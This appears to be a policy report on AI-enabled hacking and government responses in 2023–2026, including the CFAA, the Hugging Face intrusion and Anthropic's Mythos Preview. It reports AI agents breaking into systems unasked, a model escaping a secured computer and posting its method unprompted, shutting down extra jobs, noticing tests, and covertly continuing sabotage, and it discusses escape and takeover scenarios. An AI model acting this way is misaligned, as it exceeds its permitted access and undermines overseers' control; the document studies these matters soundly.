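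Computer security also had money and some access to government. The Hewlett Foundation spent more than $100 million on cyber policy between 2014 and 2023. In August 2023, with White House support, over 2,000 people at the DEF CON hacking conference tried to make chatbots misbehave. Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute, had the head of GCHQ on its advisory board and a security company, Trail of Bits, among its first partners. But the field seems to have lacked a group whose main purpose was to persuade governments that hacking with AI could be catastrophic.

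### The letter of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, the day after CrowdStrike announced its record quarter, more than 100 organisations signed an open letter warning of a wave of AI-enabled attacks. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Visa and Mastercard, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). The timing also mattered for OpenAI, which had published its report on how its agents broke into Hugging Face the day before. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that such breaches had led some technology and government leaders to call again for curbs on AI.

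OpenAI's letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, said there was "a limited window" to strengthen defences. It asked every organisation to treat security as an emergency and governments to pay for defending essential services. It asked AI companies to give defenders money, training and access to their models, and to make sure people could trace what AI agents did. It did not ask anyone to delay or limit a model, and it called the worldwide spread of cyber capabilities a potential "net positive". TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* noted that the letter contained no deadlines, binding requirements or sums of money.

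Most of the signatories stood to gain from these proposals. Security companies would get customers, AI companies would get more users for their most capable models, and governments would pay part of the cost. The proposals were also sensible, because many hospitals and water companies cannot afford good security. A letter with that many signatories can include only what all of them accept, so leaving out limits doesn't show that every signatory opposed them. Anthropic, for example, had been restricting access to its best hacking model for months. Peterson, in *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, explained that his security company, Sophos, had signed because it had long believed in openness. Researchers had said roughly the same about Wassenaar.

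### The security experts who were not persuaded

Three weeks later, several security experts told Johnson that the accounts of catastrophe had gone too far. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne took the recent intrusions by AI agents seriously, but he thought people were using them as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments". He did not think that an AI system able to hack everything would necessarily control everything and then kill everyone.

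A former Anthropic employee said that nobody could unplug a frontier model because it would copy itself to thousands of computers. Matt Tait, who used to work at GCHQ, replied that these models run only on what are effectively supercomputers in data centres, so there was "a zero chance" of the best ones escaping to run elsewhere. This is a strong objection to the idea that a frontier model could hide on home computers. It applies less to smaller models, or to agents that attack from where they already run, such as those that broke into Hugging Face while running on OpenAI's own systems.

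Ciaran Martin criticised an essay in which Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Martin said this was "not a credible warning", because Amodei had not explained how the agents would break in, persist, or escape the police. Those are reasonable questions for anyone predicting a catastrophe, and Dubber and Lazar had at least tried to explain how agents would persist.

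Rob T. Lee, of the security training organisation SANS, thought his profession was missing from the discussion. On 16 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders invited Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra to brief senators on the dangers of AI. In *Secure What Is Already Here*, Lee (2026) complained that none of the three had made a career in cybersecurity, forensics or incident response, although he acknowledged that Cotra had helped to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion.

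Lee wanted senators to hear about costs. In 2016 the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked cameras and video recorders, made Twitter and Netflix unreachable for most of a day, and the hijacked machines cost the attackers nothing. Whoever ran a botnet of AI agents would have to pay for computing, either through an account that the AI company can shut off or by running computers that use a lot of power. He noted that no one had published what the Hugging Face attack cost to run, whereas investigators had spent about $400,000 on AI to reconstruct it. His argument counters the idea of a free, unlimited swarm, but these costs would not stop a state with a budget, or agents that steal their computing power.

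One briefing in 2026 is weak evidence of who was absent in 2023, and SANS sells training to the people Lee wanted included. He could still be right. Interests can help explain why someone speaks up, but they don't affect whether a botnet could hold the internet to ransom, which depends on computers and money.

Interests are also too flexible to explain much alone. Guerrero-Saade said that established controls can handle the threat, and a critic can point out that SentinelOne sells those controls. If he had predicted an apocalypse, the critic could have said that fear sells SentinelOne's products. Because the company's interests fit either statement, they don't explain why he made the one he did. Changes over time are more informative. Security companies had the same reasons to promote fear of AI hacking in 2023 as in 2026, but Kurtz could credit an AI model with record sales only after Mythos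 Preview.

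## Did existing cyber policy absorb the problem?

An official who heard a warning about AI hacking in 2023 could send it to the agencies that already handled computer security. Passing a new danger to the relevant experts usually makes sense, but specialists tend to describe new dangers in terms of the work they already do. If this explanation is right, the agencies treated AI hacking as a matter of patches and incident reports, politicians assumed somebody was dealing with it, and few people asked whether the AI models themselves were dangerous.

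### How a policy monopoly works

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described this pattern in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). In what they called a policy monopoly, a small set of institutions and experts controls an issue, partly because outsiders accept a particular idea of what the issue is about. They called that idea the policy image, and they used the term policy venue for the institution with authority to decide the issue. Outsiders mostly leave an issue alone as long as it looks technical, so people who want change try to alter its image and take it to a friendlier venue.

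One of their main examples is American nuclear power. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors, a single joint committee of Congress supervised it, and the public associated nuclear power with cheap electricity and progress. By the 1970s critics had recast nuclear power as a safety and environmental issue and taken their case to courts, state regulators and other congressional committees. Congress split up the commission in 1974 and abolished the joint committee three years later. *Nuclear Energy* (2006), a working paper from the Norwegian research institute CICERO, applied the theory to Britain's nuclear industry and found some support for the theory but also weaknesses in it.

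Computer security was never such a tight monopoly, since several agencies compete over it in Washington alone. But the theory still predicts that if the cyber agencies absorbed AI hacking, their documents would treat it as a technical matter of protecting computers and assign duties to the people who run them.

### The rules that took in AI

Incident-reporting laws covered AI attacks without needing to mention AI. The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, gives essential services 24 hours to send an early warning of a serious incident and 72 hours to send a fuller report. Britain has had a 72-hour rule since 2018. Congress passed a similar law in 2022, though CISA had not finished the detailed rules by the end of 2025. The duty to report under these laws doesn't depend on the attacker's tools, so a hospital would report a break-in by an AI agent much as it would report any other.

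Other institutions dealt with AI more directly.

| Place | Existing institution or law | What it added on AI | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | A framework for managing AI risks (2023) and a supplement on generative AI (2024) | Organisations that build or use AI, voluntarily |
| United States | CISA's partnership with industry | A playbook for sharing information about attacks on AI systems (2025) | AI companies and their customers, voluntarily |
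| United Kingdom | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the technology ministry | A code of practice for AI security (2025) | Organisations that develop or deploy AI, voluntarily |
| European Union | Cyber Resilience Act (2024), on the security of products containing software | A high-risk AI system that meets these requirements also meets the AI Act's cybersecurity rules | Manufacturers |

The British code was to become the basis of a global standard through the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, according to the NCSC.

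NIST's 2024 supplement is a good example of existing cyber policy absorbing the problem. It lists twelve risks and gives help with CBRN weapons its own entry, but it puts help with hacking under "information security", along with the theft of AI models and tampering with their data. A company would naturally assign that entry to its existing security team.

Most of these measures treat an AI system as something to protect. A model that was extremely good at hacking could satisfy nearly all of them if it were well guarded against theft.

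The European Union is the main difficulty for this explanation. It had at least as much cyber law as Britain or the United States, yet its Code of Practice has signatories assess their own models for cyber offence. Defenders of the explanation could reply that the EU was writing an AI law anyway, and put a new AI Office in charge of supervising these models instead of its cybersecurity agency. Britain also created a new body, AISI. If that reply is right, whether a government created a new venue mattered more than how many it already had.

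### What the cyber agencies advised

British and American cyber agencies treated AI hacking largely as a problem of securing AI systems. Their guidance began less than four weeks after the Bletchley summit, when the NCSC and CISA published guidelines for secure AI development with partners in other countries. The NCSC's *UK develops new global guidelines for AI security* presented them as building on the summit's legacy. The summit had discussed catastrophe, but the guidelines were about protecting AI systems from attackers, for example by checking suppliers, guarding the model and keeping good logs. CISA (2023) stressed that they applied to all AI systems, "not just frontier models".

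The guidelines contain some advice on limiting models. The version published by the Australian Signals Directorate (2023), a partner agency, advises developers to apply controls against malicious use and to make users opt in to riskier capabilities. It also recommends security tests before release, but safety tests are outside its scope.

The table sorts eight of the main documents by subject.

| Date | Document | Main subject |
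|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Guidelines for secure AI development | Securing AI systems |
| January 2024 | NCSC forecast to 2025 | Ordinary defence |
| April 2024 | NSA guidance on deploying AI | Securing AI systems |
| May 2025 | NCSC forecast to 2027 | Ordinary defence |
| May 2025 | NSA guidance on data used by AI | Securing AI systems |
| December 2025 | CISA and Australian guidance on AI in industrial equipment | Securing AI systems |
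| May 2026 | Joint guidance on AI agents | Securing AI systems, including from their own behaviour |
| June 2026 | Statement by the heads of the Five Eyes agencies | Ordinary defence |

Five of the eight are mainly about securing AI systems and three about ordinary defence. None is mainly about limits on what a model can do or who can use it.

The forecasts show how the agencies' habits shaped what they looked for. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published by the NCSC in January 2024, assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", meaning advanced AI that transforms society. It said this assumption should be kept under review because a breakthrough could matter a great deal for malware and zero-days. The assumption was reasonable for a two-year forecast, but it set aside the kind of AI that had most worried people at Bletchley. The NCSC announced the paper as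 a warning about ransomware and urged people to take protective measures.

In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* warned that "technical surprise is likely". It also raised the concern that AI developers would rush models to market, because a rushed model might be insecure and let attackers in. It did not discuss delaying a model because it was too good at hacking. It expected criminals to try to get around developers' safeguards on AI models, but the implications it drew were about everyone else's resilience.

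The agencies' language changed more in 2026. NCSC-NZ's *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services*, the New Zealand edition of the joint guidance on agents, covers risks from an agent's own behaviour as well as attacks on it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to consider alternatives that may be less risky, including dropping repetitive tasks of little value. This is a limit of sorts, but the customer has to apply it.

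In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies said they expected frontier models to transform hacking within months. The actions they recommended to leaders included rehearsing for incidents and, as Digital Watch's *Five Eyes agencies urge action on AI cyber risk* reports, cutting unnecessary access to systems. They wrote that success would come from "getting the basics right". The agencies had changed their view of the danger much more than their advice, which is probably the best evidence that existing cyber policy absorbed the problem.

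A competent agency might also have recommended basic security measures because they were the right answer. Even specialists who thought the old methods inadequate often concentrated on protecting AI. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, concluded that established cyber practices alone could not fully deal with the new threats. Its top priority was deterring other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI assets, followed by better sharing of information about incidents. AI systems that attack the computers they run on ranked fifth on a separate list of the most cost-effective priorities. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security.

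All eight guidance documents came after Sunak's speech and Biden's order, so they do not show that absorbing the problem into existing cyber policy kept ministers calm in 2023. Biden's order also included a duty to report hacking tests, so some officials had already looked beyond the cyber agencies.

### Biology was crowded too

Biology also had plenty of rules. American laboratories must register before they can hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the FBI checks the people who will handle them. Congress tightened this system in 2002, after the anthrax letters. From 2012 the government also required extra review of some experiments it funded, such as those that might make a listed pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. Britain has made laboratories declare their holdings of listed pathogens since 2001. An official worried about AI and pandemics could have sent the problem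 to the people who ran these systems and asked them to improve security for stored pathogens.

The number of existing rules does not distinguish cyber risk from biological risk, which weakens the explanation that cyber policy absorbed the problem. Its defenders need to show that the biological rules had a gap that mattered more than any in the cyber rules.

Rules on pathogens mostly control physical samples, but a virus can also be built from synthetic DNA if its genetic sequence is known. American researchers made poliovirus this way in 2002, and a Canadian team later recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA it had bought by mail for about $100,000. No American law required DNA sellers to screen orders, though the government had issued guidance in 2010 and many large sellers screened voluntarily. The screening was easy to evade. In a test approved by the FBI, Rey Edison, Shay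 Toner and Kevin Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 sellers, and 36 of them shipped the fragments.

Worry about AI did help prompt action on this. Biden's order on AI led to a plan, published in April 2024, under which federally funded researchers would buy synthetic DNA only from sellers that screened orders. Trump ordered a revision in May 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July again called for screening. But this duty falls on researchers and DNA sellers, and it would be worth having even if chatbots did not exist, so it fails the second test for an entry point, as Britain's rules for hospitals do.

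Biosecurity rules also left a gap that only AI companies could close. The rules covered samples and funded experiments, but not a company whose chatbot explained to a stranger how to grow a virus. In 2025 Anthropic filled this gap with safeguards on the model itself, Claude Opus 4. But cyber policy had the same gap. No cyber agency controlled whether a model could write an exploit, and the incident-reporting laws did not apply until somebody had been hacked.

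The gap in existing policy may have been harder to see in cyber. A hospital hacked with AI's help looks like any other hacked hospital, and the same people repair it. In biology, governments had relied partly on few people having the skill to misuse a pathogen, and AI companies were warning that this would change. The biological warning may therefore have been harder to assign to an existing agency, although no official is known to have said so at the time.

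### When nobody meant to break in

Computer crime law is the clearest case of existing policy failing to absorb the problem. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without permission. As Just Security explains, a person generally acts "knowingly" if they are aware of the facts that make the act criminal, even if they don't know it is illegal. The law easily covers a gang that uses AI to rob a hospital, and an executive order of June 2026 directed prosecutors to prioritize such cases.

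The Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 did not fit existing cyber policy. OpenAI's agents broke in during a test, and nobody at the company had told them to. If a person had done the same things, prosecutors would very probably have had a case, but no OpenAI employee had done them. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts would produce something like a confession.

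Some lawyers think the CFAA may already be enough. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) pointed to a clause that covers people who intentionally access a computer without permission and recklessly cause damage. They argued that it could be reckless to have a highly capable, internet-connected model exploit vulnerabilities with its safeguards off. They also cited Robert Morris, whose 1988 worm spread and caused damage without further instructions from him. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991.

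The commentary *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* identifies the weak point in this argument, which is that the clause requires intentional access and allows recklessness only about the damage. Morris meant his worm to enter other people's computers, but no evidence has appeared that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to enter Hugging Face's, so Morris's conviction helps a prosecutor less than it seems to.

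Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, told Johnson that ignorance is an excuse only once. He thinks that after several such incidents, AI companies know what their agents can do. That argument would be strong in a negligence case but is less convincing under the CFAA, because Justice Department policy requires proof that defendants knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Knowing that an agent might break in somewhere does not meet that requirement.

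The CFAA works better when a company chooses the target. In March 2026 a federal court ordered the AI company Perplexity to stop using its browser agent to shop on Amazon for customers (Wu, 2026). Perplexity had built the agent to help with such requests, so the court did not have to consider whether the visit was an accident. According to the headline of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), an appeals court's position is that such an agent can't violate hacking law but the person using it might.

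Civil law may offer a simpler route, because a court can order compensation for carelessness without finding a criminal. Ohm told senators that state negligence law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair business practices could both apply (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). At a House hearing in December, a Republican and an industry ally also argued for using existing laws (Johnson, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, 2026).

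In September 2026 a legal nonprofit sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The suit also relies on a second state law, in force since January, that bars AI developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit. Even without that defense available to OpenAI, the nonprofit may still have to prove its allegation that the company acted "knowingly".

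The case for changing federal law rests largely on what prosecutors have said they could do under current law. Leonard Bailey, who once led the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not look to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in its current form for these hacks. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reported that FBI director Kash Patel suggested the bureau would concentrate on people who build models to commit crimes. That would leave out every company that had disclosed an intrusion of this kind. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) also said Congress might need to act, because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in.

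Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). The bill would place a direct duty on AI developers, with prison as a possible penalty.

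One problem with the bill is that almost everything would depend on what a court considered reasonable, because every leading AI company tests its models for hacking ability and knows they can hack. The wording might also worry firms that sell penetration-testing tools, as the Wassenaar rules did. Bailey doubted that an amendment would help much, since laws like the CFAA are supposed to be neutral about technology. Ohm preferred strict liability, which would make developers pay for the harm their agents cause no matter how careful they had been.

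Other members of Congress turned to an existing agency, NIST. In September 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler responded to the same intrusions with the Stop Rogue AI Act. The bill would direct NIST to write standards, guidelines and best practices for securing AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

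## How did governments respond when AI became skilled at hacking?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It did not plan to release the model to the public. Over the next three months finance ministries, central banks, intelligence agencies and the White House responded, and most told banks and other businesses to improve their defences. The White House also ordered a process for testing AI models, but made participation voluntary for companies.

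### What Anthropic announced

In a few weeks of testing, Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another, in the widely used video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that someone with an ordinary user account could take complete control of a machine. Maintainers had patched all of these before Anthropic described them.

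Project Glasswing began with 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic wanted to give them a head start because it expected other developers, perhaps including some less careful ones, to have similar models soon.

It also lacked safeguards that could separate attackers from defenders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes programs that sort suspicious requests into three groups. Requests to develop a computer worm are almost never innocent, those to develop an exploit sometimes are, and those to look for vulnerabilities usually are. Anthropic only monitored its vetted partners' requests and blocked none, so that they could use the model for defence. For future public models, it planned to block the first group and much of the second.

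Anthropic's main safety framework did not require any of this. The company stated in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold the model did "not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The version of the policy then in force was five days old and had no threshold for cyber, so Anthropic discussed hacking in a separate chapter from the tests the policy required. It concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, based on its assessments of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research.

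So Anthropic held back its most capable model largely because of a danger that was not on its main list of catastrophic risks. The company deserves credit for this, but the omission also means it could have released the model without breaking that policy. The footnote does not make clear whether Anthropic's separate framework under California law, which does cover cyber offence, would have prevented a release.

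### The banks hear first

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several large American banks to warn them about Mythos Preview and similar models. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) broke the story. The meeting was a little less dramatic than that headline suggests, because most of the executives were already in Washington for other meetings, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Bessent could act so quickly because Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the launch. Canada's finance ministry and central bank held their own meeting with bankers that Friday.

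Within two weeks the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from many countries, was collecting what its members knew about the model. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, said officials had "work to do" to judge how serious a risk it posed compared with others such as private credit and the energy crisis, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

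The International Monetary Fund explained most fully why a hacking tool should worry a central bank. Its *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), published on 7 May, points out that banks share much of their software and many of their suppliers, so one flaw can expose many banks at once. If several banks could not make payments, people might lose confidence in the others too. Banks that ran short of cash might have to sell assets quickly, which would push down prices and hurt institutions that had not been hacked.

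The IMF called this a potential "macro-financial shock", which was much closer to a catastrophic framing than anything the cyber agencies had said in 2024 and 2025. It thought the danger was limited for the moment because few people had access to the most capable models and because the specialised software inside banks is harder to study than open-source code. It expected both protections to erode quickly and doubted that containing the models could replace durable defences. It therefore directed most of its recommendations at banks and their supervisors, urging them to test how the financial system would cope with a severe attack, stop intrusions from spreading, and practise restoring essential services.

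Britain's authorities, too, were alarmed by the models and responded with conventional advice. In a joint statement on 15 May, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct, judged that the best AI models could already do more than a skilled human hacker, faster and for less money. They told firms to replace outdated systems, fix vulnerabilities more quickly, watch their suppliers and consider their insurance. They added in a note at the end that the statement was not meant to introduce new expectations.

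The finance ministers of the G7 (2026), a group of seven rich democracies, met in Paris three days later. Their communiqué discusses frontier AI models after Ukraine, critical minerals and small parcels, in a paragraph on cybersecurity that also covers quantum computers. The ministers had an existing group of cyber experts map the risks and opportunities. Their separate paragraph on AI was about its use in finance and its effects on productivity and jobs. They evidently saw Mythos Preview more as a computer security development than an AI one.

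Some central bankers were calmer. Spain's central bank, in *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026), thought Mythos Preview might not prove much better than its rivals, but would still be another step in the steady improvement of attackers' tools. It expected several such tools to appear. It also noted that Anthropic had invited a small group of American firms to use the model, which left regulators elsewhere in an awkward position. By July, staff at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, argued in *A Mythos moment?* (2026) that AI strengthens both attackers and defenders, but that the costs may favour attackers.

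None of the official statements from April and May asked an AI company to change how it releases models. But on 31 August, Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, urged authorities in the G20 countries to support the "safe and responsible" release of models (FSB, 2026).

### What Mythos did to classified systems

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and that it took hours, not weeks. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. The Associated Press reported his remarks in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

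The NSA's own testers had reportedly used the model to look for weaknesses in the government's networks, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Some people online had wrongly taken Warner's remark to mean that an AI had attacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, then warned against taking even the original remark literally. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and very particular conditions, and he regretted leaving that out.

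TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing* also reports a milder account from an unnamed official, who said Mythos found vulnerabilities within hours. The difference matters because finding a flaw is not the same as breaking in. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of new models at the time, so he had reason to choose the most striking version of what he had heard.

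Even in the milder version, a model found flaws within hours in networks that the NSA itself protects, which would have given ordinary companies good reason to worry. But nobody outside government can tell how serious the flaws were, or whether a skilled human team with the same access would have found them too.

Eleven days after the hearing, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued their joint warning. Reuters' *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026) described it as light on details.

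They addressed boards and executives, and argued that good security protects market confidence and long-term value. The worst outcome they described was a major operational and financial crisis. They did not mention biological weapons or loss of control. They called on technology vendors to act but proposed no duties for the developers of AI models.

### An order signed at the second attempt

President Trump had planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May. The White House had already invited the heads of AI companies, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump rejected the draft a few hours before the ceremony, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

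He signed an order in private on 2 June. BGR called it a scaled-back version of the earlier one, but Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it nearly identical to a draft that had leaked in May. Lennett described the postponed draft the same way. If Pompilio and Lennett are right, the twelve-day delay changed very little.

Much of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) concerns the government's own computers. The part about AI models gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to complete two tasks.

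The agencies' first task was to create classified tests of how good AI models are at hacking and choose a threshold on those tests. A model that scores above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

The second was to design a voluntary arrangement with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two can choose together which "trusted partners" get it next. The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public might wait considerably longer, though the Associated Press and others described this as a review before public release.

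This is close to what Anthropic had just done by itself, except that the government would have received access before the partners. It could also have slowed Anthropic down. The company's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, and many partners had been using the model for several weeks by 7 April. If the government had received access on the same day as the staff and partners had waited the full 30 days, they would have waited until 26 March, and some of the defenders would probably have started later than they did.

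Trump also ruled out mandatory government approval of new AI models, the obvious next step. The section on models ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for them.

The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities by 2 July, with help from the NSA, CISA and companies that volunteered. The clearinghouse would prevent duplicate searches, verify reported flaws, and decide which to fix first. This was a sensible response to the flood of reports that AI had created, and ranking them might help overworked maintainers. But the order provided no new money for repairs. Trump asked his budget office to look for existing grants that could go to people developing AI tools for vulnerability detection, although finding flaws had already become cheap.

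CISA had a large share of this work, but *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, reports that the agency had lost nearly a third of its workforce since January 2025. Warner opposes the administration, but the administration seems to have accepted that there was a problem, because by the end of June it had pledged to rehire 600 people, according to his office's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Secretary Mullin’s Pledge* (2026).

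### A model switched off

Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any licensing power, the administration forced two AI models offline.

On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a limited version of its newer model Mythos 5. On 12 June the administration directed the company to keep all foreign nationals from using either model, including people living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said that it could comply only by switching off both models for every customer, and that the government's concern about a possible security issue did not justify doing so. Straight Arrow described the directive as the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to an AI model, and said its legal basis was contested.

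The directive did not technically contradict the order, since the licensing clause limits only the powers in its own section. But a developer who read that clause as a promise to leave new models alone would have been badly mistaken.

The directive also shut out some of the people trying to make AI safer, including the UK AI Security Institute, which had tested Mythos Preview in April and May. More than 100 security experts and executives asked the administration to withdraw it. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, and that many in the group regularly used other models for the same work. If so, switching off one company's models would do little to stop attackers but would take a useful tool away from defenders. By October, Anthropic was offering a later version, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualified.

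### Was it a reversal?

Trump's administration generally opposed regulating the AI industry, so an order to test models for dangerous abilities struck some people as a reversal. The law firm McDermott gave a milder version of this view in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised companies that the voluntary arrangement could become the basis for stronger federal oversight. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, however, saw little change.

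A comparison with the order Trump revoked helps to show how much he had put back.

| | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers named | CBRN weapons, hacking, evading human control | Hacking |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than a set amount of computing | Those above a classified level of hacking ability |
| What developers do | Must report training plans, security measures and test results | May give the government early access |

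Trump's version improves on Biden's by selecting models based on tests of what they can do, rather than using the amount of computing as a rough guide. It is narrower or weaker in every other respect. The administration had supported voluntary testing before Mythos Preview existed, when Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the government to evaluate whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or CBRN weapons.

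The text of the order better supports the sceptics. The White House's press summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), fairly describes it as a way to advance American innovation and strengthen cybersecurity. The people who saw a reversal have a stronger case if they point to the directive of 12 June, in which a government that opposes regulation in principle compelled a company to restrict a product three days after its release, with no published standard for when it might do so again. BGR, whose clients follow such policy closely, called the voluntary arrangement a workable starting point. Companies may well prefer a predictable process to a sudden directive.

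### Did cyber pass the tests?

Cyber did very well on the first test, which is whether officials name a danger first. It was the only danger from AI models that Trump's order told agencies to test for, and it was what finance ministers wanted to talk about when frontier models came up. Officials had not put cyber first in 2023, when Sunak mentioned cyberattacks in the same sentence as fraud.

Officials now gave cyber risk a higher priority, but they still grouped it with much the same kinds of risk as before. The IMF grouped AI hacking with financial crises, and the Five Eyes agencies grouped it with threats to business. None of the main official statements from these three months grouped it with pandemics or described large numbers of deaths. Officials had started to worry about AI because of hacking, but most of them were worried about economic damage.

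The second test is whether the danger produces duties for AI models or their developers, and the result is mixed. The order created government testing of new models, which counts, though companies can decline to take part. The directive was binding, but it applied to only one company and concerned users' nationality. Both are weaker than the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories had agreed a year earlier to assess cyber offence. But both were aimed at the models, which is a real change from the advice to install patches faster.

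The new process covered only cyber risk. A model that could help a novice make a pandemic virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model. The AI Action Plan and companies' own policies still addressed biological risks, but someone who first learned about AI risk from this order would have concluded that dangerous models are the ones that can hack.

Cyber risk did worst on the third test, which was whether concern about it spreads to loss of control. Trump's order mentions AI agents once, in the section on crime, as tools people might use to steal data. It does not address the possibility of agents breaking into systems without being told to.

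On the first day, Anthropic had given officials some material for making the connection. Its system card described a test in which researchers told an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the person running the test. The model found a way onto the internet and sent the researcher an unexpected email. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Anthropic stressed that the model had not obtained its own code or reached the company's internal systems. It also wrote that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far but probably posed the greatest misalignment risk of any of its models, partly because a model this good at hacking can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

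## Did hacking by AI agents turn official attention to loss of control?

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, connected Mythos Preview to loss of control three weeks after Anthropic announced the model. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argued that policymakers should treat the model as more than a tool for criminals and also ask what it would do by itself if someone gave it a difficult goal, some freedom and imperfectly enforced limits.

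Their evidence came from Anthropic's system card and from tests by AISI. When asked to end one job, an early version of the model had shut down others too. In about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test, which makes good test results less reassuring. In AISI's tests, the model never started sabotaging research on its own. But when testers placed it partway through an act of sabotage, it continued twice as often as earlier models, mostly in secret.

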